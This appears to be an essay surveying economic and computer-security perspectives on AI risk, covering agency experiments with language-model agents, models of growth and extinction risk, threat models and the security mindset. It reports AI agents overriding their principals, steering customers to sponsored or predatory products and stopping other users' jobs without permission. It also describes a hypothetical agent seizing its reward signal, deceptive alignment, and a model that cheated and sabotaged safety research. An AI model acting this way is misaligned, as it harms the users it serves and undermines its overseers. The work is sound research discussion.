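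Hanson shows that greater intelligence alone is not enough to predict disaster, so anyone who predicts one has to say what else will change. But several items on his list could get worse, since AI agents may hide more from people than employees can, and copies of one model may coordinate easily. Another item could improve, because a copy is easy to replace.

Carlier and Davidson show that the lack of catastrophes in economists' models is weak evidence of safety, because most of those models could not have produced one. They do not claim to show that catastrophe is likely. They suggest that the history of rulers killed by their own guards might be a closer comparison than ordinary employment. That comparison also makes the child monarch a less comforting example, since clever advisers can take over a kingdom as well as enrich it.

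The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong separately objected to Hanson that most models assume courts will enforce contracts, but a sufficiently powerful AI might ignore the courts. Carlier and Davidson accepted this for scenarios in which AI overpowers human institutions, but thought that otherwise people would soon stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to an agreement. This is plausible if the early failures are small and visible, but less so if systems behave well until people depend on them.

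### How AI agents respond to incentives

An early experiment, Phelps and Ranson's *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. The result is now mainly of historical interest because both models are long out of date.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, set up a more exact test. An agent can answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or it can pay a cost *k* to discover a danger that threatens its partner. If it helps, the team earns a reward of 1, of which the agent receives a share *α*. Helping is worthwhile for the agent only if

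*α* > 0.35 + *k*.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule closely, never helping when its share was just below the threshold and always helping when it was just above. Announced payoffs can therefore change a model's behavior without retraining, as the economic frame predicts. However, the payoffs were part of the task, so the model may have been doing the exercise correctly without valuing the points.

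Other models seem to have departed from the rule on purpose. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping left it worse off, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%, although both always identified which choice had the higher payoff. Their explanations sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave the partner's safety as the reason. But a model's generosity in one setting may not carry over to another. In a version where the partner was another AI instead of a script, Fable 5 sought the information in 56% of episodes when it was free and in 6% when it cost 0.15.

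In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026), language models played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated figures such as how much a client should set aside for unpaid debts. Someone then told them, without new evidence, that the estimate was too high or too low. Across twelve model settings, the models generally gave way to the partner in charge, a colleague and a reviewer from another firm, but mostly not to the client's finance chief. When the partner or the finance chief added a promise of career advancement, it had the opposite of its usual effect. The models changed their estimates less and described the offer as a threat to their independence.

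This is a poor result for anyone hoping to steer AI agents with human rewards. It may also be less reassuring than it looks, because the models recognised a textbook bribe but still changed professional judgements in response to a colleague's disagreement.

### Whose interests an agent serves

Several recent experiments place an AI agent between two people or organisations whose interests conflict. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a travel company asked a model to favour airlines that paid the company commission. A customer then asked for a flight, and the model had to recommend either a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of apparently wealthy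 customers and 49% of poorer ones.

The company had suggested this but had not ordered it, so the models were serving one principal at another's expense rather than pursuing aims of their own. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a user prompt of about thirty tokens removed the preference for sponsored products in every model. This is encouraging for customers who know to ask, but it does not solve the problem of sponsored products that are harmful in themselves, such as the predatory loans that GPT-5.1 recommended in 71% of Wu and colleagues' trials.

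In *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026), eight models advised a fictional company on whether to cut spending such as research. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In some trials the company was about to miss this target narrowly, and in others it was about to pass it. The models reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. In every case they were told to be objective, and no one asked them for favours.

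When a miss was projected, models that reported to the chief executive cut an extra 8.1% of the budget in question, compared with 4.3% for those that reported to the auditor. This gap is only weak evidence of loyalty, since it could plausibly be due to chance. A follow-up gives better evidence. A projected miss raised the cut by 12.2 percentage points when the bonus belonged to the model's supervisor, but by only 4.2 points when it belonged to another executive. Three of the eight models in the main experiment showed no significant tendency to help the chief executive, and most of the models were small or fairly old.

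Economists would recognise the result, but its usual cause was absent. A human adviser might help the boss in the hope of promotion, whereas these models had nothing to gain. Adjusting their rewards would therefore be an odd remedy. It would make more sense to change whom they report to or who checks their advice.

### Many agents with different users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when each person has a separate agent and the agents share a scarce resource. It used five models and 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. In each setting, it compared a team of agents with a single coordinator that served everybody.

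Teams did worse than a coordinator in all four settings. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, a team of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a coordinator using the same model achieved 64%. The team achieved 7% when its agents could not send messages. In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one person's explicit request about twice as often as the teams did.

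An economist might expect the agents to fight over the shared budget, and some did. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. But episodes with this interference usually produced more value overall, so respecting other users' claims was not always good for the group.

Much of the failure came from inactive agents and requests not received in time, and had little to do with greed. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%, which organisational researchers would call diffusion of responsibility. In the group orders, the request had nearly always been sent to the agent placing the order, but often had not arrived before that agent acted.

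The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of conflicting interests, because the coordinator both served all the users and saw all their requests. A test with separate agents that share one goal but each see only some of the requests would show how much of the gap comes from conflicting interests and how much from divided information.

The remedies that worked suggest that information and procedure mattered a great deal. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. For the group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes in which Opus 5 teams had failed. The teams honoured the request in 45.5% of plain reruns. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1% without changing anyone's incentives.

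## Economics: growth, bottlenecks and the price of catastrophic risk

Economists also ask how much danger a society should accept to get richer. They treat similar questions as routine, since governments weigh some risk of death against benefits when they build roads or approve drugs. Economists likewise weigh AI risk against the benefits of AI, so the response they consider sensible depends on how large those benefits are and how soon they arrive.

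### How much risk to accept for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but might kill everyone. Society chooses how long to run it. Running it a little longer is worthwhile as long as

*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*,

where *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for an average American today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a year's consumption is around $40,000.

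If the risk is 1% a year, society should stop when *v* reaches 10. People value their lives more as they get richer, but how much more depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. *v* then rises slowly, reaching 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years at 1% a year is about 67%, so the best choice in this case is to accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

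If each doubling of consumption adds only half as much well-being as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total risk of 4%. If each doubling adds only a quarter as much, the total risk worth taking is about 2%.

The yearly risk matters just as much. At 2% a year, society should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility, because 2% × 6 is 12%, which is more than 10%. Jones chose 1% and 2% as illustrations and calls them "completely made up".

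His second model doesn't require a yearly figure, because the whole risk comes at the moment society adopts AI. He then calculates the highest risk worth taking if the alternative is consumption growth of 2% a year without AI.

| What AI brings if people survive | Nearly logarithmic utility | Each doubling adds half as much | Each doubling adds a quarter as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
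| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

The middle column shows why even infinite consumption may not justify much risk. On a scale where being dead scores 0 and an average American's life now scores 6 a year, a life of infinite consumption would score only 7. Adding up all future years, with less weight on later ones, gives 325 for ordinary growth and 350 for infinite consumption. The risk is therefore worth taking only if the chance of survival is above 325/350, or about 93%.

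If AI brings 10% growth and also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the total rises to 458 and society should accept a risk of up to 29%. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because extra years do not lose their value the way extra money does. Jones describes these years as being "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

In the model, people who care about the distant future are more cautious if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also lengthens lives, every later generation benefits, and giving the future much more weight raises the acceptable risk above 90%. This is partly because the model holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives increase the population for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, a utilitarian who weighted all generations equally would accept a risk of up to 50% to double everyone's lifespan.

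Many people would reject these conclusions, and Jones identifies an assumption they could dispute. His model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk of dying is the same. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths would set a lower cutoff. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting. Even if a 29% risk were worth taking, it would be foolish to accept it when ten years of safety research might reduce it to 5%.

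The calculation also assumes that whoever decides cares about everyone's losses. An AI company would collect much of the profit from success but bear only a tiny part of the harm from extinction, so it might go ahead even when the risk is well above the cutoff.

### What it is worth to reduce the risk

Jones later took it for granted that companies would develop AI and asked how much to spend on making it safer. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life when they write safety rules. At that price, removing a 1% risk of death is worth

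1% × $10 million = $100,000

per person, which is more than average yearly GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger lies ten to twenty years away, this could justify spending 5–10% of income a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, although Jones does not suggest that this was the right amount.

The calculation counts only people who are already alive, so it supports large spending on safety without relying on the controversial claims about future generations that often accompany arguments about extinction.

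However, $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and money might remove only some of it. Jones's main example assumes that half of the risk would remain regardless of spending, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. A rough approximation then suggests spending 40% of GDP every year for a decade. His full model gives 15.8%, because each extra dollar buys less safety than the last and is harder to give up.

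Spending nothing is best when

*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1.

Here *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years until the danger arrives, and *W* is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main example their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. The product would fall to 0.3 if the risk of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, or to 0.6 if the spending were five times less effective, and in either case society should spend nothing.

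Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. When he allowed the risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

The results therefore depend heavily on the probability of extinction and on how much spending would reduce it, and neither figure comes from economics. For the probability, Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5% or 10% depending on the question, and adopts 1% as a cautious figure. For the effect of spending, he tries nearly the full range of assumptions, from useless to completely effective. The calculation is most useful as a challenge to people who accept a 1% risk but oppose spending even 1% of GDP to reduce it. To be consistent, they would have to think the money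 would achieve very little.

### Why slow tasks limit growth

Many economists expect AI to change the economy gradually, mainly because most work depends on other work. Jones uses the 1986 Challenger disaster to illustrate "weak links", the essential parts of a process that limit what the whole can achieve (Conversable Economist, 2026). The space shuttle was enormously sophisticated, but the failure of a rubber seal destroyed it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive. Although computers do the calculations almost instantly, a person still has to decide what to calculate.

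*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) turns this into a model. Suppose AI became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changed. Total output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *σ* is 0, no substitution is possible. When *σ* is 1 or more, infinite output of a single task would make total output infinite. Jones and Tonetti use a *σ* of 0.3.

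Software is about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. If AI could do a third of all work infinitely well, roughly the share that Jones and Tonetti attribute to people doing cognitive tasks, output would rise by less than a fifth. But these results are sensitive to *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Automating the same third of work would raise output by half if *σ* were 0.5 and more than triple it if *σ* were 0.75. All these figures assume that displaced workers stay idle, and output would rise further if they moved into tasks that AI could not do.

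To look further ahead, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research, which improves machines and leads to more automation. They consider two possibilities.

- If machines improve as they have across American business since 1950, growth rises slowly from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

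Even the slower scenario could end in explosive growth, depending on whether machines eventually take over every task. But for the next 75 years, growth would look almost the same whether they do or not, so several decades of steady growth would be little evidence of how automation ends.

The estimates of past automation are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". From those estimates they calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true rate of automation were half the ChatGPT estimate, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

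Jones warns against concluding that gradual growth will give people time to make AI safe. Weak links slow the benefits of AI because production requires every link to hold, but an attacker has to break only one. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to GDP, yet it could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Whether economic training misleads

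In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that studying economics makes people worse at thinking about future AI. He meant AI that could do whatever an ambitious adult can, such as founding a company, conducting research or learning to operate an unfamiliar robot.

He first objects that economists classify AI as capital, alongside equipment such as injection-moulding machines. A moulding machine does nothing until somebody uses it, whereas the AI he has in mind would look for opportunities by itself, as workers and entrepreneurs do.

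Byrnes also thinks that looking for the price at which a market settles would not work for such AI. When a population grows, the extra people find new things to do, so labour does not become worthless. When factories make more of a product, it usually gets cheaper. AI workers would become cheaper to make as their numbers grew, yet would keep finding profitable work. Byrnes concludes that the market would never settle and that growth would drive further growth. He compares this to humanity's rise from a few thousand people to 8 billion. One reader of his essay added that economists expect steady growth because they rarely look back more than a century, and that growth looks explosive over a longer period.

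The economists' best answer is that their models already allow for this. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can replace people completely at any task, however economists classify the machines, and growth can explode. Tasks that machines cannot yet do well delay the explosion. Their examples include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Byrnes's imagined AI could do these jobs by definition, at least with suitable robots, so much of the dispute is about when such AI will exist, and economic training gives no special insight into that.

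The complaint is fairer when economists leave their assumptions about technology unstated. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Byrnes objects that Acemoglu assumed, without discussion, that no fundamentally new AI techniques would appear during that decade. The economists Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 points, so economists disagree even about the near future.

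*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) makes more specific criticisms of an earlier version of the weak-links model. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, but Coey argues that companies would have the strongest incentive to work on the bottlenecks. The model also does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular. Coey concedes that suggesting such additions is much easier than building a model that includes them. Bayesian Investor (2026) expects automation to come sooner than Jones does and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, far above even Jones and Tonetti's faster case.

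Byrnes's last complaint is harder to answer. Introductory economics teaches that trade makes both sides better off than isolation, but a much stronger party may gain even more by killing the other and taking its property. A moulding machine has no motives, so someone who thinks of AI as capital may never ask about its motives. In his work on risk, Jones chooses a number for the chance that AI kills everyone, and the weak-links model includes no such danger. These models can help people decide how to respond to a given risk, but they don't show where it comes from. Economists who study delegation do consider conflicting aims, so the complaint does not apply to all of economics.

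It is unclear whether economics courses cause this blind spot. Byrnes relies on economists' writing and his conversations with them, and he accepts that many computer scientists and neuroscientists make similar mistakes. Some economists who replied to him recognised the problem in their colleagues, while others said economists merely expect less capable AI. Nobody in the exchange had compared students' views before and after a course, as researchers did with the judges who studied economics.

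### Output and research in 2026

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because programmers adopted AI early and their work passes through stages whose output researchers can count. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), three economists studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

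| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Finished releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. This is what the weak-links model predicts if people still have to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

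But some of the drop may come from how they measured output. An AI that writes wordier code or saves its work more often will raise the early measures without doing anything more useful. A release may also contain more improvements than it used to. Either would make the bottleneck look tighter than it is.

Evidence from users avoids some of these problems. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any marketplace. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may be slow to discover them. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations and do not cover software that companies write for their own use.

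Better tools have not removed the bottleneck so far. Line-completion tools raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, while agents working alongside developers raised lines of code by 741% and releases by only 20%. The gap between code and releases might narrow if AI took over more of the reviewing.

National statistics do not yet show explosive growth. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that US output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% that quarter. Quarterly figures are volatile, though, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts the increase over the whole year at 2.1%. Output per hour and income per person are different measures, but 2.1% is much closer to the 2% at which Jones and Tonetti's slower case begins than to the 4.2% of their faster one. This modestly supports gradual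 change so far, but it does not show how much of the 2.1% is due to AI.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

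*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the test results, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusions.

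Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. An economist would reply that some slow step, such as running large experiments, is likely to hold research back eventually. METR's finding does not rule out such a bottleneck, but anyone relying on one should now say what it is and when it will start to limit progress.

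The acceleration at Anthropic is compatible with slow growth in national productivity. Better scores on well-specified tasks, like extra lines of code, may be early gains that take a long time to reach the rest of the economy. But the danger from AI depends on what the models can do, and they can do serious harm without first transforming kindergartens or building sites. A government that waited for a surge in GDP before preparing for dangerous AI might wait too long.

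## Computer security: reasoning from an adversary

An economist needs the probability of a catastrophe to decide how much to spend on preventing it. A computer security researcher usually starts instead by assuming that somebody wants the system to fail and asking whether they could make it fail. A safe that springs open on one day in 10,000 is good if the day is random, but useless if burglars can work out which day it will be.

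Security researchers write down their assumptions in a threat model. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, explain that a threat model states what a system guarantees, against which threats and under what conditions, and what the system does not protect against. A short threat model for the firm whose AI agent deleted its database backups might read as follows.

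- Protected: the backup copies.
- Threats: a mistake by the agent, or an outsider who gains control of it.
- What the agent can do in either case: anything its permissions allow.
- Not covered: an employee with full access who deletes the backups on purpose.

Taking away the agent's permission to delete backups would deal with both threats, but the firm would still need separate protection against its own staff. Hall and colleagues consider such exclusions essential because no single definition of "secure" suits every system. They find that AI researchers say more about what their systems guarantee than about which failures those guarantees don't cover.

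A cautious threat model also assumes that the attacker knows how the system works. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military communication system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Hall and colleagues grant that secrecy can make an attack harder but warn that relying on it creates a false sense of security. Developers who applied Kerckhoffs's principle to AI would not count on a model's ignorance of how they test it.

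The cryptographer Bruce Schneier writes in *The Security Mindset* that engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail. He and a friend once opened a toy ant farm and found a card to send off for the ants. The friend was surprised that a company would post live ants, but Schneier was more interested that it would post them to anyone whose address he wrote on the card. He suspects that this habit of thought is much harder to teach than any technical skill. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, he writes that a reliable program has to cope with random errors, but a secure one has to cope with "an intelligent and malicious adversary" who tries again and again.

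### Safety analysis and security analysis

Safety engineers also think about failure, but they try to estimate how often it will happen. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that the recipient will notice if noise has garbled it. A 16-bit checksum misses only about one random garbling in 65,000. That rate doesn't apply to a forger, who can change the message and recalculate the checksum so that the recipient notices nothing.

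Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complains that people working on AI confuse safety analysis with security analysis. She uses "safety" to mean stopping a system from harming its surroundings, and "security" to mean stopping hostile surroundings from harming the system. A safety engineer lists hazards and rates each one for severity and likelihood. In one example, she rates the severity of a language model producing biased text as "critical" and puts the likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

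Some security teams score software flaws for severity and likelihood too, but Khlaaf considers these scores subjective and objects to proposals to use them to rank AI harms. She also objects to how AI developers use the term "red teaming". In security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. AI developers mostly use the term to mean probing a model for harmful answers, which Khlaaf thinks is closer to stress testing. A company that reports a lot of red teaming may therefore have learned little about how it would cope with a real attack.

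Khlaaf prefers safety analysis for harms that AI systems cause, but she admits it has its own problem. Although engineers can measure how often a valve sticks, nobody can yet estimate how often a large AI model will fail in some new way, because its design determines how it learns, not what it learns. She suggests assessing each use separately, since a self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city.

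Misaligned AI is hard to place in this scheme. Khlaaf's definition makes it a safety problem, because the harm would go from the system to the world. Lin and colleagues also count it as safety, because nobody intends the harm. But if a misaligned AI looked for ways around its restrictions, its failure rate in ordinary use would be as misleading about its safety as the checksum's error rate is about forgery. The argument for borrowing from computer security therefore depends on whether AI systems will look for ways around their restrictions.

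### Carrying the mindset over to AI

Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *AI safety mindset* that a sufficiently capable AI would pose the same kind of problem as an adversary, even if it were not malicious. He reasons that a system that is very good at maximising something may find a way to do so that its designers never considered, and that they can foresee this only by searching as hard as the system will.

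His main example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that programmers would control the signal and use it to train the agent. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that the agent would get more reward by seizing control of the signal itself. The agent would still be working as designed, because it is built only to maximise reward.

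Another computer scientist, Jürgen Schmidhuber, suggested that an AI rewarded for finding better ways to compress what it observed would take up science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could earn much more reward by arranging to receive long encrypted strings of zeros, followed by the key. The data would look random until the key arrived, and would then compress to almost nothing.

Yudkowsky also explains why security is harder than ordinary engineering. A bridge builder needs to find

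a design *d* such that *d* stands up,

while a security designer needs to find

a design *d* such that, for every attack *a* that the opponent can think of, *d* survives *a*.

A bridge that stands has been shown to hold at least ordinary loads, but a security system that has survived every attack so far may still fall to the next one. Yudkowsky therefore wants researchers to presume that any new AI safety proposal is flawed until other people have tried hard to break it. He also wants them to take bizarre failures seriously. If a space probe's software crashed only when seven planets lined up, NASA would still fix it, because the crash would show that the design is flawed.

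Yudkowsky concludes from this that the first line of defence should be an AI that does not want to hurt anyone, rather than stronger security. He thinks an expert asked for an operating system that would stay unhackable for a century, with the world at stake, should answer, "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that." Experts can make it very expensive for a foreign government to read someone's files, but he doubts that anyone could keep out an opponent as far above people as people are above mice.

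A professional security tester reached a similarly bleak view in *Security Mindset*, after more than twenty years of attacking and defending software. The tester used to ask developers to imagine at least three ways to abuse every new feature, and found that a system would suffer any kind of failure it had not been designed to resist. Even after a decade, the tester knew scalable ways to prevent only about 80% of the flaws in web applications. The tester concluded that people should expect "total annihilation" from an unaligned superintelligence.

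The tester's experience is better evidence that flaws are everywhere than it is for that conclusion. The essay itself mentions TJX, whose share price quickly recovered after one of the largest data breaches in history. The tester answers that much of the harm from a breach falls on customers, and that a misaligned superintelligence would harm everyone. This is a good reason to expect companies to take too little care, but it doesn't show how likely the disaster is.

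### Whether there is an adversary

Pope, who also rejects the analogy between training and evolution, thinks the security mindset is a poor guide to training AI. He points out that most fields are unlike computer security and that machine learning has its own oddities. Developers can often double a model's size without changing anything else, and the model still works. Doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks makes the rocket explode, and adding random parts to an encryption scheme usually ruins it. These examples show that training is more forgiving than cryptography in some respects, but they don't show whether a trained system might turn against its developers.

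His more important objection is that the training process is not an adversary. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop hardly any, because attackers will switch to whatever gets through. But a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time will keep doing so, because the training process does not search for weaknesses in the method.

The arithmetic both supports Pope and limits how reassuring his point is. Suppose a defence fails against 1% of attacks, chosen at random. The chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is

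1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and a clever attacker would do better than random. But if developers used Pope's 99% method to train 100 powerful models, and the failures were independent, they would also have a 63% chance of producing at least one model with bad values. Even a single use would carry a 1% risk, which is large if the failure could kill everyone.

Pope accepts that a model faces adversaries once it is in use, because some users try to make it misbehave. But he doesn't think it must resist them perfectly to count as aligned. He says a parenting book based on the security mindset would be terrible. He also argues that extreme pain or starvation could make any decent person act badly, and that the important thing is that decent people try to avoid being in that position.

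One reader of Pope's essay replied that AI is meant to be intelligent, so developers have to ask what happens when the system thinks about their safeguards. Pope answered that the laws governing training do not reason about developers' safeguards. He agreed, though, that a misaligned AI would, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. The reader agreed that training is not trying to trick anybody. Both, like Yudkowsky, want to avoid creating a hostile AI.

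They disagree about how easily training would create one. The reader thinks that most combinations of training data and scoring rule would produce a misaligned AI, so choosing a good combination requires the security mindset. Pope thinks that large models have already learned from text how people expect them to interpret limited instructions. Neither view comes from computer security. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made a similar point. The commenter accepted the assumption that a powerful maximiser will exploit whatever it is told to maximise, but found it much more speculative that ordinary training might produce a malicious superintelligence.

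Training also takes a long time, which makes Pope's distinction less clear. If a model became deceptively aligned halfway through, as Hubinger and colleagues feared, its developers would be training an adversary from then on. In an Anthropic experiment, a model learned to cheat and then tried to sabotage safety research, which shows that training can produce a system that works against its developers, at least in tests. In 2026, AI agents also broke into outside companies' systems during security tests. Neither case shows how often ordinary training produces a model with hostile aims of its own.

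The commenter also argued that the security mindset has drawbacks, because AI researchers often risk failing through too much caution as well as too little. A safety method that resists every imaginable trick is no use if it makes AI 100 times as expensive to run, because companies will not adopt it. The commenter would therefore look for workable methods first and make them robust later, and guessed that this would have been the right approach in the early days of cryptography. That order makes sense if there is time to make the methods robust, but METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to makes that less safe to assume.

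### Flaws found and flaws exploited

Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences against inputs designed to make AI models misbehave. These results are good evidence for the security frame's claim that a determined opponent can probably find a way through, but they don't show how often opponents actually do so.

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, became public in October 2026 and show how hard this is to judge. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found the underlying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they did not seem exploitable. In 2026 another team, with some help from AI, worked out how to exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that PHP's maintainers had known of the problem. The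 maintainers relied on their own inability to see how anyone could use the bug, which is the mistake that Yudkowsky's space probe example warns against.

The PHP Foundation released fixes on 21 October, and many people expected a wave of attacks on websites that had not installed them. Irei (2026) recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that warnings filled the news and social media, and organisations around the world rushed to respond. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that a day after the release, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked. A few days later, SC Media UK published *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

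Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported on 28 October that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) seems to describe the same campaign, and attributes it to a suspected China-linked group that had help from AI. Amazon also found that somebody had exploited the flaws before the fixes came out. Break-ins in the dozens are hard to reconcile with either Ferreira's headline that the exploit "ravages servers" or the idea that nothing happened.

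GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) shows why an average can mislead in such cases. By 28 October, the company's decoy servers, which record attacks, had logged 209,276 attempts from 414 internet addresses. Two had succeeded, or about one in 100,000, but both came from the same address within an hour and a half of each other. Most of the other attackers had probably not worked out how to exploit the flaws, so their failures are weak evidence of the danger from someone who had.

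It is also hard to say whether the alarm was exaggerated. Whittaker, who had expected mass attacks, says they did not come at once because the largest web hosts had received the fixes in advance and the flaws were difficult to exploit. If the early fixes prevented mass attacks, the warning worked. But Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) found that nearly 30 million servers still lacked the update two weeks later. Attackers would probably have broken into many of them if the flaws had been easy to exploit, so the difficulty must have mattered too. In early December, Irei was still asking whether the episode had been an emergency or an overreaction.

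### What a worst case implies about probability

Finding a flaw proves that a failure is possible. To get from there to a probability, someone also has to estimate whether a capable opponent will exist and will use the flaw. For misaligned AI, a simple version of the calculation is

*P*(disaster) = *m* × *f*,

where *m* is the probability that developers create a powerful misaligned AI, and *f* is the probability that their defences then fail.

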